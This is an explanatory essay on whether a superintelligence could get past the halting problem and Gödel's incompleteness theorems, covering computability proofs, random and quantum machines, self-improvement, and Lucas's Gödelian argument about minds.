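# Whether superintelligence could overcome the limits of computation and proof

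## The theorems, the Church–Turing thesis and what overcoming them would mean

Computability theory is the branch of mathematical logic that studies which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve given unlimited time and paper. Its founding results are negative. In 1928 the German mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann described the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem, as the main problem of mathematical logic. The problem was to find a mechanical method for determining whether any given logical formula is provable, and they expected such a method to exist. In 1931 the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent set of axioms of the usual kind settles every question of arithmetic. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that the method Hilbert wanted is impossible. The most famous result of this kind, closely related to Turing's, is that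 no single program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

A superintelligence is a mind, usually an AI, that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any present system across many general domains. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, the collective form is especially good at work that splits into parallel parts, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", a definition that Pablo and Leo's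 *Quality superintelligence* takes from Bostrom. If greater intelligence alone could overcome the theorems, the quality form would be the most likely to do so.

### Programs that read programs

The informal idea behind the theorems and the Church–Turing thesis is the algorithm, which logicians of the 1930s called an effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) lists four conditions for such a method: it consists of finitely many exact instructions, it yields its result in finitely many steps, a human with pencil and paper could carry it out, at least in principle, and doing so requires no insight or ingenuity. Long division qualifies. Because the conditions set no limit on time, so does the truth-table test for formulas of propositional logic, even though the tables grow so fast that nobody could finish one for a formula with a few hundred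 variables.

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, replaced the informal notion of computation with an exact one. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol from a finite set. The machine scans one square at a time and is always in one of finitely many internal states. A finite table determines everything the machine does by giving, for each combination of state and scanned symbol, the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. Turing's first example has four states and prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever.

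He then showed how to turn any such table into a whole number. His coding turns the four-state machine into a 47-digit number. Since a machine's table is only a string of symbols, a second machine can read it off a tape. Turing worked out the full table of a universal machine, which takes the description of any other machine and reproduces its computation. The stored-program computer is a finite version of the same design. The theorems below all use the fact that, because of this coding, a program can take any program as its input, including itself.

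### The halting problem

The halting problem is the task of deciding, for every program and input, whether the program ever stops. A universal machine can simulate the program and report when it stops, but if the program runs forever, so does the simulation, and no report comes. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) point out in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that the hard part is detecting in finite time that a program will not stop.

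Suppose that somebody has managed it and has written a program H. Given any program p and input x, H(p, x) finishes after some finite time and correctly answers either "halts" or "runs for ever". Using H as a component, write a second program, D:

```
D(p):
    if H(p, p) answers "halts":
        loop for ever
    otherwise:
        stop
```

D takes the text of a program p, runs H to determine whether p halts when given its own text as input, and then does the opposite of H's answer. If H exists, D is easy to write. When D is given its own text, it loops for ever if H(D, D) is "halts" and stops if H(D, D) is "runs for ever". H is wrong in both cases, so no program can give the right answer for every program and input.

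The proof assumes only that H is a program. H might be three lines long or might contain all of mathematics and a model of the physical world, and the construction of D would still work. The proof also gives a specific case on which H fails. Someone could patch H to get that case right, but the patched version is a new program, and it fails on a new D. No finite number of patches is enough, because a candidate that failed on only finitely many cases could be made perfect by adding a list of corrections, which the proof rules out. Every candidate therefore fails on infinitely many cases, either by giving a wrong answer or by giving none.

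The formulation of this theorem comes from the logician Martin Davis in the early 1950s, though textbooks and popular books regularly credit the theorem to Turing. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) collects many such attributions. Turing's own question was whether a machine is "circle-free", meaning that it prints digits for ever. He remarked that the quickest proof might leave a reader with the feeling that "there must be something wrong", so he chose one in which it is easier to see what goes wrong. His imagined machine goes through the whole numbers in order, uses a supposed tester to pick out those that describe circle-free machines, and copies the first digit of the first such machine's output, the second digit of the second's, and so on. Eventually it reaches its own number. The tester cannot reject it, because a machine built this way never stops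 printing. But if the tester accepts it, the machine must next copy a digit of its own output that it has not yet produced, so it gets stuck.

Halting is only the simplest of many undecidable questions about programs. Rice's theorem, which the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, covers nearly all questions about what programs compute. If a property depends only on a program's input–output behaviour, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide which programs have it. The proof turns any test for such a property into a halting test. Suppose the property is "correctly adds any two numbers", and Q is a program that does so. To learn whether p halts on x, one can write a new program that runs p on x, discards the result and then behaves exactly like Q. This program adds correctly if p halts on x, and otherwise never gets as far as adding,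 so a test for correct addition would answer the halting question. The same method works for any property that a never-halting program lacks, and for the remaining properties one tests for the opposite. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as how long it is, which are often trivial.

Englert and colleagues describe a thought experiment on a related question. An engineer whose loyalty is in doubt delivers the control software for a railway switch, along with its full source code. A robot must release her if the software is safe and detain her if some input would make it send a train onto a track where people are working. One of the two choices is right, and the code contains all the information needed to determine which. Yet no algorithm makes the right choice for every program she might have written, even if she truthfully promises that her program always finishes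 quickly. Her promise rules out infinite loops, but the robot must still determine whether any of infinitely many possible inputs would send a train onto that track.

### From halting to incompleteness

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference, and a machine can check its proofs. Gödel came to prefer a definition based on Turing's work, in which a formal system is "any mechanical procedure for producing formulas" and the provable formulas are the ones it produces. A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, sound if it proves only true statements, and complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation.

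Incompleteness follows from the halting theorem in a few lines. *Incompleteness Ex Machina* (2019) sets out the argument, which has long been a favourite of computer scientists. Let F be a sound formal system that can express statements of the form "p halts on x". A modest amount of arithmetic is enough, since programs and their runs can be coded as numbers. If F were complete, a program could decide the halting problem by generating the proofs of F one after another until it found a proof of "p halts on x" or of "p does not halt on x". Completeness would guarantee that the search ends, and soundness that the answer is true. Since no program can decide the halting problem, F is not complete.

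A slightly different program gives an example of a true statement that F cannot prove if F is consistent. Let G be the program that, given a program p, searches the proofs of F for one of the statement "p does not halt on its own text", and halts if it finds one. If G halted on its own text, F would contain a proof that it does not. But F could also prove that G does halt, by writing out the finite run step by step, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, G runs for ever on its own text, and F cannot prove this, although we have just derived it from the assumption that F is consistent.

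Gödel's original argument of 1931 predates Turing machines. He assigned numbers to formulas and proofs, so that statements about provability became statements about arithmetic, and constructed a sentence equivalent to the claim that no number codes a proof of that sentence. His proof dealt with one system, Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. To show that the system could not refute the sentence either, he needed an assumption somewhat stronger than consistency. He assumed that the system does not prove that some number has a property while also proving, for each number, that it lacks the property. J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936 by using a different sentence. In the modern form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, any consistent formal system able to carry out a certain amount of arithmetic has a statement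 in its own language that it can neither prove nor refute. Logicians call such a statement independent of the system.

Gödel's second theorem is that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Detlefsen (1998), in *Gödel's theorems*, explains that the proof works by carrying out the first theorem inside the system. The reasoning above that "if F is consistent, then G never halts on its own text" is elementary enough to carry out in F. If F could also prove "F is consistent", it could prove that G never halts on its own text, which a consistent F cannot do.

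Gödel's incompleteness theorems apply only to sets of axioms that some program could list. Popular summaries tend to get this condition slightly wrong. *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?* (Wolchover, 2026), for example, describes the result as ruling out completeness for any finite set of axioms. But Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for the whole numbers, has infinitely many axioms and is still incomplete. The set of all true statements of arithmetic, taken as axioms, is consistent and complete, and the theorems do not apply to it because no program could list it. A mathematician who somehow had access to that set would not be limited by the theorems, which is why people who hope to escape them so often appeal to non-mechanical insight.

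Provability is also undecidable. *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023) gives a short argument in which a computable translation turns the question "does this program halt on these inputs?" into a proposition that is provable exactly when the program halts. An algorithm that could always tell whether a proposition is provable would therefore solve the halting problem.

### Two theses that are not theorems

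Everything so far concerns Turing machines. To conclude that no method solves the halting problem, we need the Church–Turing thesis, which connects the informal notion of a method to the formal one. It says that a Turing machine can compute whatever an effective step-by-step method can compute. The converse is obvious, since a patient person can follow a Turing machine's table by hand.

The case for the thesis is strong, but it is not a proof. Church first proposed defining effective calculation by a notion of his own, based on repeated substitution, and Gödel called the proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Turing's analysis seems to have won him over. Turing asked what a human clerk does when calculating and observed that the clerk can tell apart only finitely many symbols, can take in only so many at a glance, alters them one at a time, and passes through only finitely many relevant states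 of mind. A machine can copy each of these features. Church's and Turing's definitions turned out to pick out exactly the same functions, and so did every later attempt at a definition. The logician Georg Kreisel was unimpressed by this agreement and asked what excludes "a systematic error" common to all of them. Gödel came to doubt that the relevant states of mind are finite in number, because he thought the mind in use is "constantly developing". Turing himself thought that all arguments for the thesis were at bottom "appeals to intuition". Saul Kripke, and separately Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich, have since argued that the thesis can be proved, but their proofs start from premises about what computation is, and a sceptic can doubt those premises instead. The thesis covers only routine calculation, and there the doubt looks weak after ninety years, because a Turing machine can carry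 out every effective method that anyone has examined.

The Church–Turing thesis is about people who work by rote, and the definition of an effective method explicitly excludes insight. In a typical overstatement, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil writes in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence, Part 2* that, according to the thesis, a problem no Turing machine can solve is also beyond human thought. Church and Turing did not claim this. Someone who believes that human mathematical insight goes beyond computation, as defenders of the Gödelian argument about minds do, can consistently accept the thesis.

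Turing proved that his universal machine can compute whatever any Turing machine can. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett as saying that Turing had proved more, namely that the machine can compute whatever any computer of any architecture can. The broader claim that no physical process can compute more than a Turing machine can is the physical Church–Turing thesis. The physicists Stephen Wolfram and David Deutsch each proposed a version of it in the mid-1980s. Logic cannot settle the thesis because it is a claim about the laws of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question, although none of the proposed machines stronger than Turing's has been built.

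For a superintelligence that runs on digital hardware, the argument depends little on either thesis. According to Englert and colleagues, every known digital computer, every network of them and the standard designs for quantum computers can compute the same things as a Turing machine, though they differ in speed. Such a superintelligence is a program, so the halting theorem applies to it directly, as a mathematical result. The two theses matter only for someone who hopes that a mind could be something other than a program, or could build something other than a computer.

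### What the theorems leave open

The halting theorem shows that no single program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts. It does not show that the question is unanswerable for any particular program. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. A program could search for a counterexample and halt if it finds one. For more than three centuries, nobody knew whether such a program would halt. Andrew Wiles's 1994 proof established that it would run for ever, using methods very different from watching the program run.

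In the technical sense a single question is always decidable, and for a rather cheap reason. Take two programs, one that prints "yes" and one that prints "no". One of them gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which. The same goes for any finite list. For ten halting questions there are 1,024 possible tables of answers, and a program that looks up its answers in the correct table decides all ten. A correct table exists for every program up to a million characters long, and the theorem does not forbid anyone to possess it. What it forbids is a program that would produce the correct table for every length on demand. The word "undecidable" therefore applies only to infinite classes of questions. (Logicians also use it for a statement that a given system neither proves nor refutes, which causes endless confusion; "independent" is the safer word for that.)

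Incompleteness is relative in a different way, because a statement is unprovable only in a particular system. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, but ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can. ZFC cannot prove that ZFC is consistent. Any independent statement becomes provable once it is adopted as an axiom, so for a reasoner free to choose axioms, the difficulty is knowing which ones to trust. The theorem also does not apply to substantial parts of mathematics, because they cannot express enough arithmetic. The theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication and Alfred Tarski's version of elementary Euclidean geometry are both complete, and for each there is an algorithm that can decide every statement.

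### Four things "overcome" could mean

Because the theorems rule out so specific a thing, whether a superintelligence could overcome them depends heavily on the verb.

Overcoming these limits could mean refuting a theorem, which is hopeless. Englert and colleagues compare the halting theorem with the ancient proof that no fraction squares to 2, and write that an algorithm for the halting problem "does not exist and will never be conceived, even in the Platonic sense". A greater intellect would find neither the fraction nor the algorithm. The proof of the halting theorem above fits in a paragraph, so it is unlikely to contain a flaw that every human reader has missed, as a long proof might.

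Overcoming the limits could mean answering every halting question correctly. The theorem would still hold, provided that whatever gives the answers is not a program. Turing later called such an imagined device an "oracle". A superintelligence would have to be an oracle, contain one or build one, so overcoming the limits in this sense depends on whether minds or physics go beyond what Turing machines can do. An AI running on ordinary chips could not answer every halting question, however well it was trained.

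A third possibility is to answer every question that anybody cares about. People will only ever pose finitely many, and a lookup table could in principle hold the answers to any finite set, so no theorem rules out a system that gets all of them right. No theorem guarantees success either. Some of the questions may be independent of every axiom system that mathematicians have reason to trust, and others may have proofs too long to find or write down. How far a very capable system would get is partly an empirical question, and AI systems have begun to provide evidence on it. The halting theorem would still hold even if a system answered every question people posed, because the theorem covers all programs, including those nobody had asked about.

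The last sense is to arrange things so that the limit no longer matters. In the story of the railway switch, the robot has trouble because it must judge whatever code the engineer hands over. The railway could instead require her to supply a machine-checkable proof of safety with the code, and refuse any software without one. It would reject some safe programs, but no train would run onto the closed track because of a wrong guess about undecidable code, and nobody would need to solve the halting problem.

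## Whether more speed, memory or self-improvement changes what can be computed

Intelligence alone cannot overcome the halting theorem if the behaviour of the superintelligence, S, is computable, meaning that some program would give the same answers as S to the same questions. That program can take the place of H in the halting proof, so there is a program D on which S gives a wrong answer or none. The proof does not depend on how S arrives at its answers, so making S cleverer does not affect it.

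The premise requires only that a program could reproduce S's answers. S need not be a digital computer or think in steps that resemble a program's. S can also learn from experience and might answer differently tomorrow, because whoever writes D can copy S in the state it is in when the question arrives. The premise holds for an AI on ordinary chips, because such an AI is itself a program. Whether it holds for human minds is an open question. In *Will AI Succeed?*, Rapaport (2022) sees the job of AI research as finding out how much of cognition, if any, a program can reproduce.

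S may well be intelligent enough to read D, recognise the copy of itself inside, and foresee that D will do the opposite of whatever the copy answers, but this does not help S answer correctly. Even if S declines to answer, D stops, so the correct answer was "halts". A person of ordinary intelligence who watches D stop then knows the answer that S could not correctly give. That does not make her a better mathematician than S, because if her own behaviour is computable, somebody could build a version of D that does the opposite of whatever she answers.

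### Faster, larger and more numerous machines

Speed affects only how soon an answer arrives. Suppose a program halts after 10²⁰ steps. A computer that executes a billion steps a second needs about 3,200 years to finish running it, and one a trillion times faster needs a tenth of a second. If a program runs forever, neither computer can establish this just by running it. Both can search for a proof that the program never stops. If a proof exists, the faster computer will find one sooner, but the slower one would eventually find it too.

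Adding memory to a real computer brings it closer to a Turing machine but never takes it past one, because Turing's model already has an unlimited tape.

Adding more agents does not change what can be computed either. One machine can simulate a million agents by running one step of each in turn and passing messages between them. It is a million times slower but reaches the same results. If the agents copy themselves, the machine adds the copies to the rotation. The same argument applies to Bostrom's collective superintelligence, however well organised, provided that its members are computable and a program can generate them all. The argument would not apply to an infinite population in which each member started with the answer to a different halting question, but such a population would be equivalent to an oracle.

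Real computers have finite memory, which makes their halting problem solvable, unlike that of Turing machines. Phillips's *Computability and Probabilistic machines* quotes the mathematician John Conway, who wrote in 1971 that any actual machine is "finite in the obvious sense" of having finitely many parts. A computer with 300 bits of memory, counting everything that can change while it runs, and no outside input has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Each state determines the next, so if the computer returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same cycle forever. Within 2³⁰⁰ steps, it must either stop or enter such a cycle. A larger machine can therefore determine whether the small one stops by simulating it and counting its steps. If the small machine is still running after 2³⁰⁰ steps, it will never stop. The larger machine needs roughly 300 bits for the simulated memory, another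 300 for the counter, and a little more to run the simulation.

The method also needs time. A memory of 300 bits, enough for about 37 characters of text, has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, and counting to that number at 10¹⁸ steps a second would take about 5 × 10⁵⁴ times the present age of the universe. There are cleverer ways to analyse many particular programs, but this is the method that works for all of them. For a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, the number of states has about 41 billion digits.

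None of this contradicts the halting theorem, which concerns programs with unlimited memory. Deciding halting for finite machines is also of limited use in mathematics. On a 300-bit machine, a program that searches for a counterexample to a conjecture about whole numbers will run out of room once the numbers become too large to store. Knowing that the search ends this way does not settle whether the conjecture is true. Since D needs only slightly more memory than the H inside it, no finite machine can decide halting for every machine a little larger than itself.

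### Random and quantum machines

The argument so far does not quite cover a program that tosses coins, because such a program may give different answers on different runs. To include it, we can write the answers to all halting questions as one endless sequence of digits, whose nth digit is 1 if the nth program halts and 0 if it does not. Could a coin-tossing program print this sequence with a probability of, say, one in a thousand?

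Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved in 1956 that if a machine with a fair coin prints one particular infinite sequence with any probability above zero, then some program without a coin prints it too. No program without a coin prints the halting sequence, which records which programs eventually stop, so a coin-tossing machine prints it with probability zero.

*Probabilistic Constructions of Computable Objects* (Rumyantsev and Shen, 2013) gives a short proof. Suppose the coin-tossing machine outputs the sequence with probability 0.001. By trying more and more possible runs of coin tosses, an ordinary program can calculate ever better lower estimates of the probability that the machine's output begins with any given string of digits. As the string follows the sequence further, this probability falls towards 0.001, and at some point it drops below 0.0012. From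 there on, the two possible next digits can't both have a probability above 0.0006, but the correct one does, since its probability is at least 0.001. So the program waits until its estimate for one of the digits passes 0.0006, prints that digit, and repeats. The digits before that point can be written into the program's code because there are finitely many of them.

As Phillips explains, the 1956 result still holds if the machine only has to print each correct answer with a probability above one half and each wrong answer with a probability of at most one half. Such a machine might be almost certain to make a mistake somewhere in the infinite list, but an ordinary program could still produce the correct list. *Infinite computations with random oracles* (2013) reaches the same conclusion from a related theorem by the logician Gerald Sacks. It notes that the theorem answers a possible objection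 to the Church–Turing thesis, that a computer making random choices might compute something no deterministic device could.

Randomness does take a machine beyond the computable, in a trivial sense. A machine that prints an endless series of coin tosses will almost certainly print a sequence that no program could, because there are only as many programs as whole numbers and far more infinite sequences. Rumyantsev and Shen reproduce a less trivial example, in which a coin-tossing machine has a good chance of producing a function that no computable function bounds. But nobody can choose in advance which sequence or function will come out, so this helps only when any output with a certain property will do, not when each question on a list has one right answer.

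The 1956 theorem holds for a fair coin and for any other coin whose probability of heads is a computable number, but not for every coin. If the binary digits of a coin's probability of heads encoded the halting sequence, a machine could find those digits by tossing it. In a construction that Phillips describes, the machine makes 100ⁿ tosses, calculates the proportion of heads and prints the nth binary digit of that proportion. Each further digit takes a hundred times as many tosses, which cuts the typical error tenfold, while the precision required only doubles. The machine is an ordinary program, and all the non-computable information comes from the coin.

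Quantum computers are the other common suggestion. Grabowska and Gunia (2024), in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, call it a misconception that they enable hypercomputation, which is any computation beyond what a Turing machine can do. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer by storing its state as a list of numbers, so anything a quantum computer can compute, an ordinary one can also compute in principle. For 300 quantum bits, the list has 2³⁰⁰ entries, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so nobody will ever carry out the simulation for an arbitrary state. The quantum computer's user can't read the whole list either, because measuring 300 quantum bits gives only 300 ordinary bits. Grabowska and Gunia also argue that quantum computers cannot contribute to superintelligence. That claim needs a separate argument, since a large speed-up on some task might help to build a superintelligence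 without going beyond what a Turing machine can compute.

### Self-modification and information from outside

Self-improvement, unlike extra speed or memory, changes an AI's program, but the theorem still applies even though it is about a fixed program. Suppose that version 1 of an AI writes version 2, which writes version 3, and so on. A universal machine that starts with version 1 can run the entire chain, switching to each new version when the old one hands over. Version 1 and everything it turns into are therefore one program. Someone building D can put version 1 inside it and let the AI improve there, without waiting for the improvement to finish or understanding the later versions.

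Later versions may still be far better than version 1 at halting questions. Some sceptics have used computability theory to deny this. Their argument relies on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. An AI with no outside input may expand from a megabyte of code to a billion megabytes, but its complexity stays about the same because the original megabyte generates all the rest. The complexity can rise slightly, since one may need to specify how long to run the program. The halting proof also limits a solver by its own complexity. D is only slightly longer than the solver it contains, so no solver can be right about every program up to a length much greater than its own. The sceptics conclude that an AI with no outside input cannot become better at mathematics.

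In *Complexity and Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this a non sequitur. A solver needs high complexity to answer every halting question up to a large size, but gaining complexity does not make it a better solver. Adding random bits, for example, would raise its complexity without teaching it anything. The limit is also far above anything a real system would reach. In principle, a Turing machine with 500 states might be able to determine whether each machine with up to about 500 states halts, but Yudkowsky writes that he would "drop dead of shock" if one could do this for all machines with up to 50 states.

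He illustrates the point with a program of perhaps 400 bits that simulates a universe's laws of physics. Life evolves in the simulation, and eventually a civilisation spans galaxies and studies mathematics for a very long time. All of this has a complexity of about 400 bits, less than that of a single human brain, and receives no outside input, yet improvement has clearly taken place.

The civilisation would still have limits, which Yudkowsky tries to locate roughly. The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any two-symbol, n-state Turing machine that starts on a blank tape and halts. He thinks a mind without sensory input should never be able to determine BB(100), because a machine with fewer than 100 states could probably simulate a civilisation of equivalent power. If that civilisation could work out BB(100), a machine of at most 100 states could simulate it,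 obtain the number, run for more steps than that and then halt, which contradicts the definition of BB(100). The figure of 100 rests on a guess about how compactly physics and the request for an answer can be encoded, but the argument works for some number of states even if that guess is wrong.

The proof so far assumes that S works in isolation. If S receives input as it works, the proof requires a program that reproduces both S and its surroundings. Such a program exists if the surroundings are computable, and S then gains nothing in principle from conversation, experiments or the internet. The argument no longer applies if the surroundings are not computable. Yudkowsky imagines, for example, a light in the sky that flashes on or off to answer halting questions. An ordinary program could then solve the halting problem by watching the light and repeating its answers.

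A small amount of the right outside information can answer many halting questions. The ten questions in the previous section had 1,024 possible tables of answers, but someone who knows only how many of the ten programs halt, a number from 0 to 10, can work out the whole table. They run all ten programs in parallel until that many have stopped, and the rest must run for ever. The same method works for all programs up to a million bits long, and the number it requires is only about a million bits long.

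The difficulty is knowing that the information is correct. If the number is too high, the search for another program that halts never ends. If it is too low, the method wrongly classifies some halting program as running for ever. With the light, S can confirm an answer of "halts" by running the program long enough, but in general it cannot confirm "runs for ever". A long record of success would be some inductive evidence, but a light that was wrong only about programs that halt after 10¹⁰⁰ steps would have a perfect record too. Yudkowsky's view is that S would have to be built with faith in the light, and that the light would have to happen to deserve that faith. He adds that no light in a computable universe would deserve it. Such a light could exist only if our physics contains something non-computable, which is a separate question.

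### Whether superintelligence has to exceed a Turing machine

The logician and AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord used the same theory to argue against superintelligence itself in *Belief in the Singularity is Logically Brittle* (2012). His target was the philosopher David Chalmers's argument that human-level AI would create AI smarter than humans, which would create something smarter still, and so on up to what Chalmers calls AI++. An AI++ is as far beyond the smartest humans as humans are beyond a mouse. According to Chalmers's account in *The Singularity*, Bringsjord sorts systems by computational class, with ordinary computers at the Turing level and hypothetical machines that compute more above it. He argues that a system at the Turing level can never create one above it, so an AI that starts there never reaches AI++, and one of Chalmers's premises must be false.

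The step about creation is correct if creating means writing code, because a program that writes programs produces only more programs. But the conclusion follows only if AI++ has to be above the Turing level. Chalmers convincingly replies that if people are themselves at the Turing level, then mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein all belong to the same computational class, yet differ enormously in intelligence. Bringsjord gives no reason to think that any human is near the top of that class. His argument works only if "intelligence" means computational class, and no one who predicts superintelligence uses the word that way.

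Chalmers also questions the claim that an AI could not create a machine above the Turing level. The theory rules this out only when the AI relies on its own internal resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains non-computable processes and the AI can observe and manipulate them, a computable series of commands to a robot arm might assemble such a machine. Bringsjord also argues that humans are already above the Turing level and AI is not. Chalmers doubts that humans are above it, and answers that even if they were, it would not follow that AI is not. If humans are natural systems with non-computable abilities, then something in nature supports those abilities, and engineers could try to use it too.

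Bringsjord therefore only restates that an AI confined to computable means remains computable, which doesn't rule out superintelligence. There are other reasons to doubt a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in machine intelligence. The philosopher David Thorstad, for instance, questions the assumption that the growth would keep accelerating. This objection is more promising because whether growth keeps accelerating depends on how hard each further improvement is, not on computational class.

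Popular accounts sometimes overreach in a similar way. Raye's *Universal Limits on Intelligence* is right that neither added intelligence nor self-modification removes the formal limits, but it goes too far in inferring from Rice's theorem that a superintelligence can work out what another will do only by simulating it. The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it does not prevent one system from proving facts about another particular system, especially one designed to be easy to analyse.

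### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch accepts that minds are computable and draws a more radical conclusion than Bringsjord's. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. He concludes that "there can be no such thing as a superhuman mind as such". In his view, AIs might think faster or have more memory, but they would never use a concept or an argument that people are inherently unable to grasp.

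In *David Deutsch*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch argues that brains are Turing-complete, meaning they can run any program given enough time and memory. He concludes that hardware limits only a mind's speed and memory, and that people can overcome both limits by adopting whatever technology a faster mind uses. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that some beings might understand things beyond quantum mechanics that humans cannot, just as apes cannot understand quantum mechanics. Deutsch replies that if understanding needed special hardware, that hardware would itself be a kind of computer, and an artificial device in a human head could do its job.

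On the halting problem, Deutsch's view agrees with the argument at the start of this section. If humans and superintelligences are both computable and can both run any program, then a superintelligence has no access in principle to answers that are closed to humans. People disagree about how much this equality matters. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch says that humans and AIs will be equal "in every important sense". The mathematician Olle Häggström (2022), in the comments under his blog post *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*, replies that by the same reasoning he could not lose at chess to Magnus Carlsen, because he is a universal explainer too. An anonymous commenter objects that Deutsch never claimed universality would keep people safe from an army of robots. That objection is fair, since Deutsch's claim is about what people can understand. But the chess example shows that "in every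 important sense" is too strong, because one player can lose every game to another even if both are capable of understanding every winning line.

Patel also asks whether adults who scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey could have created the theory of quantum computing. He says that between 21% and 24% of American adults scored at that level, and that some of them could not find the expiry date on a driving licence. Deutsch answers that, brain damage aside, they could have done it with the right software, by which he means the knowledge, habits and interests that a person acquires. He may be right, but attributing the difference to software doesn't make it smaller. If a superintelligence had software that people would need centuries to develop or learn, it would be far ahead of them for those centuries, even though no law kept them from catching up.

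Running a program is also different from understanding what it does. A contributor to the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* gives the example of the Ackermann function, whose values grow extraordinarily fast. He says that with an infinite notebook and infinite time he could probably compute its value for the inputs 5 and 5, but that doing so would have little to do with understanding the result. Turing-completeness guarantees only the ability to run the program. To get from Turing-completeness to universal explanation, Deutsch needs a further claim about the software of human minds, which the theory of computation does not supply.

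Two systems that could prove the same theorems with unlimited time and memory can still differ greatly in what they can prove in practice. For example, a simple program could generate every string of symbols in order of length and keep those that are valid proofs from the axioms of ZFC. Given unlimited time and memory, it would find every theorem that anyone ever proves from those axioms. But with an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹⁰ strings of 10,000 symbols, which is only a few printed pages. Mathematicians find proofs of that length because they have better search methods, and no realistic increase in speed would make up for the program's lack of them. If the program ran a trillion times faster, it could search strings only about seven symbols longer in the same time.

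## Whether human insight already goes beyond computation

The argument that greater intelligence cannot get around the halting theorem works only if some program could reproduce the intelligent mind's answers. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas, and later the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, argued that no program could reproduce the answers of a human mathematician. If they are right, the argument does not apply to people, and the brain may be a physical object that does something no computer can. Most logicians who have studied Lucas's and Penrose's arguments think they fail, but disagree about where the error is.

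### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, reasons roughly as follows.

1. Suppose that a machine can do everything that a certain mind can do in arithmetic. The machine has finitely many parts, so it has finitely many kinds of operation and starting assumption. Somebody could write these down as the rules and axioms of a formal system, F, whose theorems are the statements that the machine can produce as true.
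2. F is consistent, because the mind it is supposed to match is consistent.
3. By Gödel's first theorem, F has a Gödel sentence, which amounts to "F does not prove this sentence", and F does not prove it.
4. The mind can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true.
5. The mind can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so the two do not match after all.

Random choices inside the machine do not affect Lucas's argument. They may determine which theorem the machine proves next, but they cannot let it take an invalid step, so the set of theorems it can prove stays the same.

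An engineer could add the missing sentence to the machine, but that produces a new machine with a new Gödel sentence that it cannot prove. The engineer could also program the machine to keep adding Gödel sentences indefinitely, but a finite rule would generate them all, and the system with that rule built in has a Gödel sentence too. Lucas compares this with the whole numbers, where for any number there is a greater one, but no number is greater than all the others.

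Turing had considered this kind of objection in 1950 and thought little of it. He called it a "petty triumph" to find a question that one machine cannot answer, since some other machine could have answered it. Lucas replies that he needs to beat only one machine at a time. Anyone who believes that minds are machines must say which machine matches a particular mind, and Lucas then has to find only one thing that machine cannot do.

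He concludes only that a mind and a machine are never the same. He grants that machines may outdo people in nearly every respect, and he calls the question on which they fail "niggling" and even trivial.

Lucas (2003) acknowledged in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospect on his argument, that the halting theorem would have been easier to prove than Gödel's theorem and applies to machines more directly. He chose Gödel's theorem because it raises a question of truth. The person in his argument watches the machine fail and also claims to know the right answer.

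### Knowing that the system is consistent

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam objected to the step in which the mind sees that the Gödel sentence is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. F can prove this conditional too, and the proof of Gödel's second theorem relies on that fact. To conclude that the sentence is true, a person has to know that F is consistent. F cannot prove its own consistency, but Lucas has not shown that a person can establish it either.

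People do seem to know that some systems are consistent. Hardly anyone doubts that Peano arithmetic is, so most mathematicians accept its Gödel sentence as true. But a machine that proves theorems from ZFC can prove that sentence too. Lucas's argument requires a person to see that a system capturing all of their own mathematical reasoning is consistent, and that system may be about as complicated as a brain. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, considers the possibility that our reasoning is some sound system F. We could then prove that F's Gödel sentence is true if F is consistent, but we could not prove that F is consistent or that the sentence is true, and nothing in our experience of mathematics conflicts with this.

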